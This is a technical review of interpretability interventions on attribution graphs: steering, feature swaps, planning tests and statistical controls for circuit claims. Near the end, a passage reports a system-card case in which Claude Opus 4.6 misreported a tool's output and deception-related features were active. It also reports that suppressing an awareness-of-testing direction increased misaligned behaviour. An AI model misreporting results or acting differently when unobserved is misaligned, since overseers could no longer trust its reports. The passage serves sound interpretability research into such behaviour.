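Supernodes also differ in size and in the strength of their edges. In the acronym example, a factor of −1 on "say _A" had only a minor effect on the "dag" logit, while a factor of −5 had a visible one. By the formula above, moving from −1 to −5 triples the change, from −2 to −6 times the feature's contribution. The effect at −1 was minor partly because "say _A" has only one feature and affects the logit mainly through "say DA_".

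Finally, other parts of the model may compensate for a change. Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility that previously inactive components dampen its effect. Researchers have seen backup attention heads take over part of the function of a disabled head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head that contributed 10 to a logit would seem to contribute only 3.

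Multiplying a feature's activation by a large or negative factor can put the model in a state that the feature could not produce naturally. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so a factor below zero always does this. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15, and warn that such states can sometimes activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A useful precaution is to report the effect at several factors, starting from zero, rather than only at the one that changed the answer.

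### Interventions in circuit-tracer

The circuit-tracer library carries out these steps in a few lines of Python. A user loads a model and its transcoders, then calls one function to record the logits and feature activations on a prompt. A second function, `feature_intervention`, takes the prompt and a list of changes and returns the new logits and activations.

Each change consists of four numbers: the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new activation. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3, to 5.0. The last number is the activation itself, so to apply a steering factor of −4 to a feature with an activation of 2.5, the user has to enter −10.

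The library uses iterative patching by default, so anyone repeating the experiments of Ameisen and colleagues has to select constrained patching. It also offers direct-effects patching, which leaves out effects that pass through other features. None of these methods requires a graph, since the function accepts any feature on any prompt.

Hanna and colleagues suppressed one set of features and inserted another in Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They found "Texas" features in the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and "California" features in the graph for the same prompt with Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original values. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, which was late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect.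 The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%.

The same function can keep a change in place while the model writes a longer text. Hanna and colleagues held the "Spanish" features at −2 times their original values at every position after the start-of-text token, and the model continued a Spanish sentence in English.

### Steering on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia offers the same kind of test without code. Users can steer single nodes or whole supernodes from the graph page, as Lin (2025) describes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The user pins at least one node, clicks "Steer", sets a strength and compares the new output with the original. For example, suppressing "Texas" in the Dallas graph produced "Albany", the capital of New York.

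To insert a feature that isn't in the graph, the user clicks "+ Add Feature", searches for a description such as "California", and picks a feature, a token position and a strength. Lin recommends searching the later layers. Automated descriptions can be wrong, so it helps to check a feature's snippets and promoted tokens before inserting it.

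## What have interventions on attribution graphs found?

Weakening an answer by suppressing a feature is only a modest result, because many kinds of damage weaken a model's output. Experiments are more informative when they test a specific prediction from the graph, such as whether one path still works when researchers cut another, or which answer appears when they replace one concept with another.

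### Separate paths to one answer

In the acronym graph, each word of the invented organisation's name activates features for its own initial, and these features together lead to "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations of one supernode at a time by −1 and measured the total activation of each of the others. Suppressing a word's supernode weakened the features for its initial, as expected from the graph. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected if those features combine the two letters.

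The sweep over end layers also matched the graph. The effect of "Analytics" on the "dag" logit weakened as the range extended into the layers that contain the intermediate features, from layer 13 on. If "Analytics" had acted on the logit directly, a longer range would have included more of its output, and the effect should have grown. The experiment used a large steering factor, so the trend across end layers is better evidence than the size of the effect.

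Other graphs suggest that two paths are largely independent. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In its graph, "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. "Michael Jordan" activates features about basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

If these paths are parallel, suppressing either one should lower the "basketball" logit without much effect on the other path. If they form a chain, suppressing the earlier part should also weaken the later part. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the logit and a comparatively small one on the other supernode, which fits parallel paths. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball, which come between "Michael Jordan" and the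 answer, also had a large effect.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the sum's last digit, 5, while others compute its approximate size, about 92. Combining them gives 95. Cutting the last-digit path should therefore produce an answer of roughly the right size with the wrong last digit.

Ameisen and colleagues again multiplied each supernode by −1, and the results matched the graph. Suppressing the last digit of either number weakened the "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" features but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate size of either number weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

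The answers themselves were harder to explain. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with "_9" suppressed, it answered 91. The graph implies only that the model keeps the approximate size and loses the right last digit, and both answers fit that. It doesn't imply that a suppressed digit turns into a copy of the other one. That would explain 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but suppressing "_9" would then give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such "numerology".

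Suppressing features later in the path spread the model's probability over a range of numbers. The range covered about five numbers when "_6 + _9" was suppressed. It was wider when "sum = _95" was suppressed, perhaps because the features for a sum near 92 were still active.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a test with a clearer expected answer. The same "_6 + _9" feature was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Suppressing "_6 + _9" had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through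 the sum features was strong enough to change the prediction.

### Swapping the step in the middle

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or by using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew contained both the two-step path and a shortcut.

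The first interventions suppressed individual supernodes. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give completions that weren't capitals.

If "Texas" is the intermediate step, replacing it with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and inserted "California" features, taken from the graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain this answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

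Other swaps also changed the answer, but inserting features for a place that isn't a US state required stronger activations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. The graph did not show how much stronger the activations had to be.

Hanna and colleagues got the same change from Austin to Sacramento in Gemma-2-2B, so the result isn't limited to one model. Single examples can't show how often a swap works, but Birardi and Paulo tested swaps on all pairs of US states. The swaps succeeded far more often with the best settings for each pair than with one fixed setting.

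Researchers can also use swaps to test whether a mechanism works across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the graphs, shared features represent the operation of finding an opposite and the word it applies to, while separate features represent the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the shared supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

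The researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, as expected if the operation is independent of language. The "say large" features weakened, and earlier features didn't change.

This swap needed six times the activation that the synonym features had on their own prompt. In all three languages, the answer switched at about four times the features' original activation. This is further evidence that the languages share a mechanism, but not that the mechanism operates at normal strength. Replacing "small" with "hot", or one language with another, also changed the answers as expected.

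However, the graphs don't fully explain the result. The "opposite" features seem to promote "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and attribution graphs leave out such effects. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their method.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes a similar swap with images. Gemma-3-4B received a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". In its graph, visual features for planets lead to more specific features, and then to one that combines the appearance of Mars with the word "Mars". The researchers suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated those they had found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth-related ones, as expected.

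This is weaker evidence than the state swaps because the researchers judged the changes by inspection and gave no success rate. They also ran all their interventions on a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the swap doesn't show that the original Gemma would respond the same way.

### Words chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

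If these features represent a plan, changing them at the line break should change the end of the line. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at each token position in turn. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The plan should also affect the words leading up to the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a word that could lead to "habit". They then let the model rewrite the whole line, drawing 500 samples per experiment, and found that the line's structure changed to suit the new ending.

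To test how often this works, the researchers inserted the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's original second line ended in "night". With the "green" feature inserted, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

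The 70% rate measures how often the inserted features control the ending, not how often the model plans an ending without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* proposes two conditions for calling such a representation a plan:

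- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later in the text, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature active on "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later, which would meet the first condition. To meet the second, it would also have to cause the model to write "is". This is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

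The simplest test in the study uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "an" before it has written the next word, "accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an".

The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen-3. When a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the planned word to zero, which should make it do worse. When it had chosen wrongly, they multiplied those features by 5, which should make it do better. Both predictions held when the right article was "an", and boosting the features produced a large improvement. When the right article was "a", neither change had much effect. "A" is much more common in English, so the planned word probably matters mainly when the model has to depart from its usual choice.

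Boosting random features didn't help, so the improvement wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The researchers also tested whether "accountant" promotes "an" directly by freezing all the other features and repeating the changes. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. The effect of "accountant" on "an" therefore depends heavily on the features between them, which is consistent with the graph.

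Planning varied with the size of the model:

| Model size (parameters) | Chooses "an" when it should | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never, because it always chooses "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often at the larger size | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active whether it succeeds or fails |

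The interventions also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that these models have an early form of the same mechanism. On a task of choosing between "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They represented the planned word but didn't adapt the earlier verb to it. Results were weaker for the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

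Couplets were a harder test because the plan has to last for a whole line. The researchers had Qwen-3 write second lines for 985 first lines on 43 topics. They then multiplied the activations of the features for the first line's rhyme sound by −3 and inserted features for a different rhyme at 7 times their original strength. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Even without intervention, the largest model rhymed only about 60% of the time, so 40% is a stronger result than it would be for a model that always rhymed. The rhyme features therefore meet the condition for forward planning.

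To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under the intervention. They then asked the model to finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing the new line than the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

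The larger models did show signs of planning over shorter stretches. In some couplets, a feature such as "say 'night'" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers steered the models with such features on 100 passages from simple stories. Larger models more often wrote whole phrases that fitted the steered word, such as "had a recurring dream". But few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the context. The results also depended on the steering strength.

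Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, changed the structure of its line to suit a new ending. The difference may reflect the models' abilities, but the tests also differed. The experiments on Claude changed features for whole words, while the couplet test on Qwen-3 changed features for sounds, which many different words can match.

### Finding the cause of a mistake

Graphs can also suggest why a model made a mistake. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) computed a graph for each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote. They trained a classifier to identify wrong steps from measures of each graph's structure, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

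They measured the classifier with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step receives a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier reached 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative, and 0.70 on school-level word problems, compared with 0.63. The patterns were specific to each kind of task, since a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on the word problems.

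Zhao and colleagues tested whether this could help correct a mistake in evaluating (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). The model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7 and reached 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. If this feature had caused the early multiplication, suppressing it should let the model add first. When the researchers set the feature to zero just before the mistake, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

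Zhao and colleagues also corrected another mistake by amplifying a feature that was too weak. They conclude that the structural patterns are causally involved in errors, but the evidence for this is thin. Suppressing a multiplication feature shows that this feature encouraged the model to multiply, but not that the overall structure of the graph, which the classifier uses, produces mistakes.

They also used a replacement model, as in the Mars experiment. This may explain why setting the feature to zero was enough, when other studies often needed negative factors. In a replacement model, the transcoder features supply the whole MLP output, so no unexplained remainder can sustain the behaviour.

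Some explanations of model mistakes still need to be tested by intervention. When researchers showed Gemma-3-4B a hand with six fingers, it answered "5". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces this answer to a path from the image through visual features for hands to features for the number five. No feature for "six" appeared in the graph, and the logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits. The model may have relied on what hands usually look like, or the image encoder may not have passed on the extra finger. Suppressing the hand features could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

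Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, describes a similar case. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features related to deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

In the graph, one path led from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result, and a stronger path led from an "ends in 91" feature in the user's message, where the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. Anthropic concluded that the model had attended to its earlier calculation and was not trying to deceive the user.

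Some of the concern remains. Features related to deception were active on the tokens after the model wrote 491. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next turn, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model then recognised its report as misleading.

The system card reports no intervention on the features in this graph. Suppressing "ends in 91" in the user's message would test the explanation: if it is right, the model should then report 492. Anthropic did intervene on Opus 4.6 in a separate experiment, but used differences in activation between paired prompts, not features from a graph. Suppressing one of these differences, which represented being in a test rather than a conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits.

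### Which predictions held

In most of these experiments, the effects went in the predicted direction. Suppressing features usually weakened the steps that depended on them and left parallel paths mostly intact. Swapping features often produced the specific answer that the researchers expected, such as "Sacramento" or 1998. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the output as the most important evidence, because constrained patching guarantees some of the agreement between a graph and the features inside the model.

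The graphs were much less useful for predicting the size of an intervention's effect. In these case studies, researchers generally searched for a strength that changed the answer instead of calculating from the graph how far the output should move. The synonym swap needed six times the normal activation, and the couplet experiments used factors found by trial and error.

The clearest failures came from explanations that went beyond the graph. The edges for 36 + 59 implied separate paths for size and last digit, and interventions confirmed those paths, but the edges didn't imply the rule that would have given 92. In Qwen-3, rhyme features influenced the line's ending, as the graphs implied, but this didn't mean that the model had prepared the rest of the line for that ending. The lack of effect on "a" is a different limit, since the features for the planned word were active but made little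 difference to the choice.

The published cases are also a favourable selection. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present examples from those successes. They chose their labels and groupings before measuring the interventions, so they couldn't fit these to the results, but this doesn't correct for the choice of prompts. Success rates over many prompts are a better guide to how often an intervention works. For example, the rate was 70% for the inserted words in Claude's poems and roughly 40% for the new rhymes in the larger Qwen-3 models.

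## What does a successful intervention prove?

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A reader could take this result as support for several claims about the model, but it supports some much better than others.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | In the Dallas example | Evidence it needs |
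|---|---|---|
| The features affect the output | Suppressing "Texas" makes "Austin" less likely | A larger effect than similar random features have |
| The label is right | The features represent Texas | Specific effects that follow from the label, including on new prompts |
| The path is right | "Dallas" leads to "Austin" through "Texas" | "Dallas" has less effect on the answer when researchers hold "Texas" constant |
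| The circuit is complete | No other important components contribute | The circuit works without the rest of the model, and the rest fails without the circuit |

The swap is strong evidence that the features affect the answer. It is also good evidence for their labels, since mislabelled features would seldom produce the right capital. It is weaker evidence for the path, because it shows that a state inserted by researchers can determine the answer, but not that "Dallas" supplies the state in an ordinary run. It is no evidence that this path is the only one, and the graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

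Even the claim that a feature affects the output needs a comparison with random features. Birardi and Paulo found that in three of their four subject areas, intervening on random features weakened the original answer more than intervening on the labelled ones did, so a weaker original answer is poor evidence for a label. The random features almost never produced the intended new answer, though.

Claims about circuits often describe components as necessary or sufficient. A component is necessary if the behaviour stops without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the others. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a standard for their graphs, because several mechanisms often contribute in parallel and the behaviour can continue when any one of them is removed.

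A circuit can be necessary for a behaviour even when most of its edges are not individually necessary. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit. On a task of naming the right person in a sentence, removing all the circuit's edges cut accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Yet only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when removed alone. In five of the seven cases small enough to search exhaustively, part of the circuit was enough for the task.

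To test completeness, researchers can run the circuit alone and then run the rest of the model without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures how well the circuit works alone as

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits in the full model, by 1 with everything ablated and by 4 with the circuit alone. The faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. If the rest of the model still gives a lead of 3 without the circuit, the same formula gives 0.5 for the rest, where a complete circuit would leave 0. The circuit does most of the job alone, but the rest of the model can still do half of it without the circuit. (This is a different measure from the completeness score of a graph, which concerns error nodes.)

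### Why the first edge almost always passes

Suppose a graph contains the path A → B → C → token, and A contributes 2 to B's preactivation of 5. If a researcher sets A to zero, keeps attention frozen and ends the patching range at the layer where B reads its input, B falls to about 3.

This confirms very little, because the researcher has directly subtracted A's output and only fixed linear maps lie between that output and B. B would fall in this way even if the original MLPs worked nothing like the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe such direct interactions as "nearly forced to be confirmed", and treat the effects further along the path as the real test.

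Changes in C and the token are informative because the original MLPs have to produce them. B is a direction that the transcoder reads, not a component of the original model, so a lower B weakens C only if the MLPs respond to that direction in roughly the way the transcoder does.

Some of the change in C may also be independent of B. If the graph has a direct edge from A to C worth 0.5, C will fall by about 0.5 whatever happens at B. If the graph implies a total fall of 1.5, a measured fall of 0.5 would be evidence against the step through B, even though C moved in the predicted direction. Researchers who report only the direction of an effect could mistake this for a success.

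A more direct test of the path is to suppress A while holding B at its original value. If A acts on C mainly through B, most of the effect on C should disappear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* similarly froze all other features and found that "accountant" then had much less effect on "an".

### Choosing the settings with the largest effect

In their main acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues reported results for the end layer at which the intervention suppressed the answer most. Because they picked the largest of several effects, its size is probably due partly to luck.

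Suppose a feature has no real effect, and each setting has a 5% chance of producing an effect that looks real. With ten independent settings, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring layer ranges give similar results, so the settings aren't fully independent and the true chance would be lower, though still above 5%.

Researchers can correct for this by giving the control the same number of chances. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does so for attention heads by swapping the labels within each pair of prompts and repeating the entire selection procedure. Birardi and Paulo applied the same idea to supernodes. For each pair of states, they also searched for the best strength with random features, and kept the best of three random sets. The supernodes redirected 72.8% of the answers and the random features only 0.7%, so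 the search can't explain the difference.

They also compared the supernodes with ungrouped features that had the same total influence in the graph, and intervening on those features redirected 4.2%. This control rules out the possibility that any equally influential features would have worked.

### Activations unlike any natural input

Large steering factors can create unnatural states in a model. Grant and colleagues call these states harmless if they make no difference to later layers, and pernicious if they activate a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. If one is activated, the intervention may produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

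Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and gave an example with three hidden neurons. The first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it to the output, so it alone determines the output.

Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. A researcher then takes the run with input 1 and patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, using values from the run with input 3. The difference between the runs along this direction adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂, so the state becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

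The patch gives exactly the output expected from a direction that carries the input, although h₃ hasn't changed. The variation in the useless neuron has activated the dormant one. Patching both neurons completely would give (3, 0, 1), with an output of 1, and the illusion would disappear.

Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in an MLP lowered the correct name's lead by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP changed it by only 8%. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location, so such a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an illusion.

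Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and disputed how often the problem arises in practice. The disagreement was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful interventions in a real model had used the wrong route.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them.

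Distrusting interventions that take the model far from its natural states did not help on one of Liu and Chen's two tasks, in which the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Two common measures of distance were worse than chance at identifying successes that used a planted pathway (AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). Those successes were, on average, closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the model's choice through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

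Their alternative limits each neuron downstream of the intervention to the range of values seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

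In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. This only partly supports the view that the illusion is rare, because the same check detected between 80% and 94% of the successes that used the more visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations.

The risk was greatest when an algorithm searched for a direction that would produce the desired answer. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the successes found this way relied on the more visible planted pathways. Liu and Chen did not test transcoder features, whose directions are learned by imitating MLPs rather than by searching for successful interventions. This difference probably makes the problem less likely for attribution graphs, although trying many strengths and layers until the answer changes also selects for success, to a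 lesser degree.

### Other components compensate

A weak result can be misleading as well, because other components may compensate for the one that researchers removed.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured this compensation in GPT-2 XL after removing ten attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits of the right answer's lead. Slightly more than half of that, 0.51 logits, came from remaining components contributing more than before. Compensation also appeared in another model when the researchers only stored the heads' weights at low precision, so it doesn't require removing them completely.

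When a model's output partly recovers after an ablation, some of what looks like backup may be reduced opposition from other components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a well-studied circuit in which some heads promote the correct name and others suppress it. When researchers removed the promoting heads, the suppressing heads also had less effect, which contributed to the recovery along with true backup heads.

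To measure compensation by a suspected backup, researchers can stop it from responding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines

repair = (result with S ablated) − (result with S ablated and u held fixed)

where S is the set of removed components and u is the possible backup. Suppose the right answer normally leads by 4 logits. Removing S lowers the lead to 3, and removing S while holding u at its original activation lowers it to 1. The repair is 2, so the simple ablation showed only a third of the loss.

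*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block's output from an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the content of the block's output, so it doesn't seem to be a reaction to just any disturbance. Size-matched disturbances are therefore a useful control for language models too.

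If multiplying the activation of a feature in an attribution graph by zero has little effect, the feature may be unimportant, or something else may have made up for its loss. Multiplying the activation by −2 instead may produce the expected answer without showing which explanation is right.

### Scores that depend on the type of ablation

Testing whether a circuit is enough on its own means replacing the activity of everything outside it, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. *Circuit Condensation* tested circuits that complete code documentation by replacing the outside activity with values from an altered prompt. When it switched to average values, the circuits for two models scored 0.00 and the one for a third scored 0.92.

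The type of ablation seems to affect results more when researchers replace more of the model. Changing ten features should therefore be safer than replacing everything except ten features, and the type of ablation matters most for claims of completeness.

Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses it but finds that even one part of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, is much harder to pass. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right.

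The type of ablation doesn't always affect the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing the relevant attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the ablation used zero, the mean or a value specific to the example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also repeated its main experiments with a second type of ablation. Checking whether different types agree takes little effort, and agreement makes a result considerably more convincing.

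Other choices can matter just as much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven settings of automated circuit discovery, using only options from published implementations. The resulting circuits had a median overlap of 4%. Even with the most influential setting fixed, the claims based on the circuits changed in 59.4% of comparisons. With circuit size held fixed and left out of the claims, they changed in 27.1%. Mahale did not study hand-labelled attribution graphs, but researchers who draw them face many similar choices.

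### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that researchers should test whether their methods also find explanations in networks with random weights.

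The paper gives an example using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and computed

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

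No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Words alone contain a lot of information about the tone of a review, and random layers preserve much of it.

Some findings pass the test. The last layers of a trained model clearly did better than random ones on the location of places on a map, but only the middle layers did on parts of speech.

These experiments concern probes, and their lesson applies most directly to labels. The paper cites earlier work that found apparently interpretable features in sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers, so a feature with a coherent set of snippets isn't necessarily part of a learned mechanism. The comparison with a random network casts much less doubt on the Sacramento swap, since a random network would not have learned any capitals.

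The paper's deeper objection is that several explanations can fit the same data equally well, so the data can't identify the right one. This objection does apply to interventions. In the paper's smallest example, components A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1.

- With B set to zero, A alone reproduces the model's behaviour.
- With A set to zero, B alone reproduces it too.
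- The circuit containing both also reproduces it.

Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help researchers choose between A and B, because the two are interchangeable. They can learn more from a different intervention, setting A to 1 when X is 0, which changes the output to 1. An explanation that contains only B can't predict this, and one that contains only A fails when researchers set B to 1. Only the circuit with both components passes every test.

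A successful intervention on an attribution graph may not show which grouping of its features is right. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas experiments, interventions using a human grouping redirected answers about as often as those using a much larger automatic one. To choose between the two, researchers would need an intervention whose result would depend on which grouping is right. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would meet that condition.

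Outperforming random components doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and all 75 outperformed every random one.

### The case for exploring first

Most defenders of exploratory work don't dispute these results. They reply that researchers browse graphs to find hypotheses, and that nobody can specify the right statistical test for a mechanism nobody has thought of yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts work that generates hypotheses without testing them. Ameisen and colleagues similarly present their graphs as a source of hypotheses for later experiments.

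Others argue that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper responds that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm also need statistical controls, because they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from other candidates.

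The reply about exploration is good as long as exploration and testing remain separate. *DifFRACT* (2026), which draws attribution graphs for image generators, reports that its researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. This rule lets readers treat the interventions as real tests. If a case study shows only the graphs whose interventions worked, readers have to trust it more than exploration can justify.

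### A protocol for one circuit

In an invented example, a model completes "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the" with "yen". Its graph contains a path from "Tokyo" features through "Japan" features to "say yen" features. A researcher suspects that the model first identifies the country and then retrieves its currency.

1. Write down the predictions before running any test. Suppressing "Tokyo" should lower "say yen" by at least 20%, and replacing "Japan" with "Thailand" should produce "baht" in at least half of the cases. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical pass marks of this kind because nobody can quietly weaken a claim after it has missed one.
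2. Choose features by a fixed rule. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counted a feature as relevant if it was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten strongest snippets. A rule like this can be applied to every prompt without looking at the results.
3. Use a few capitals to choose the layers and strengths, then keep those settings for 40 new capitals and some new wordings.
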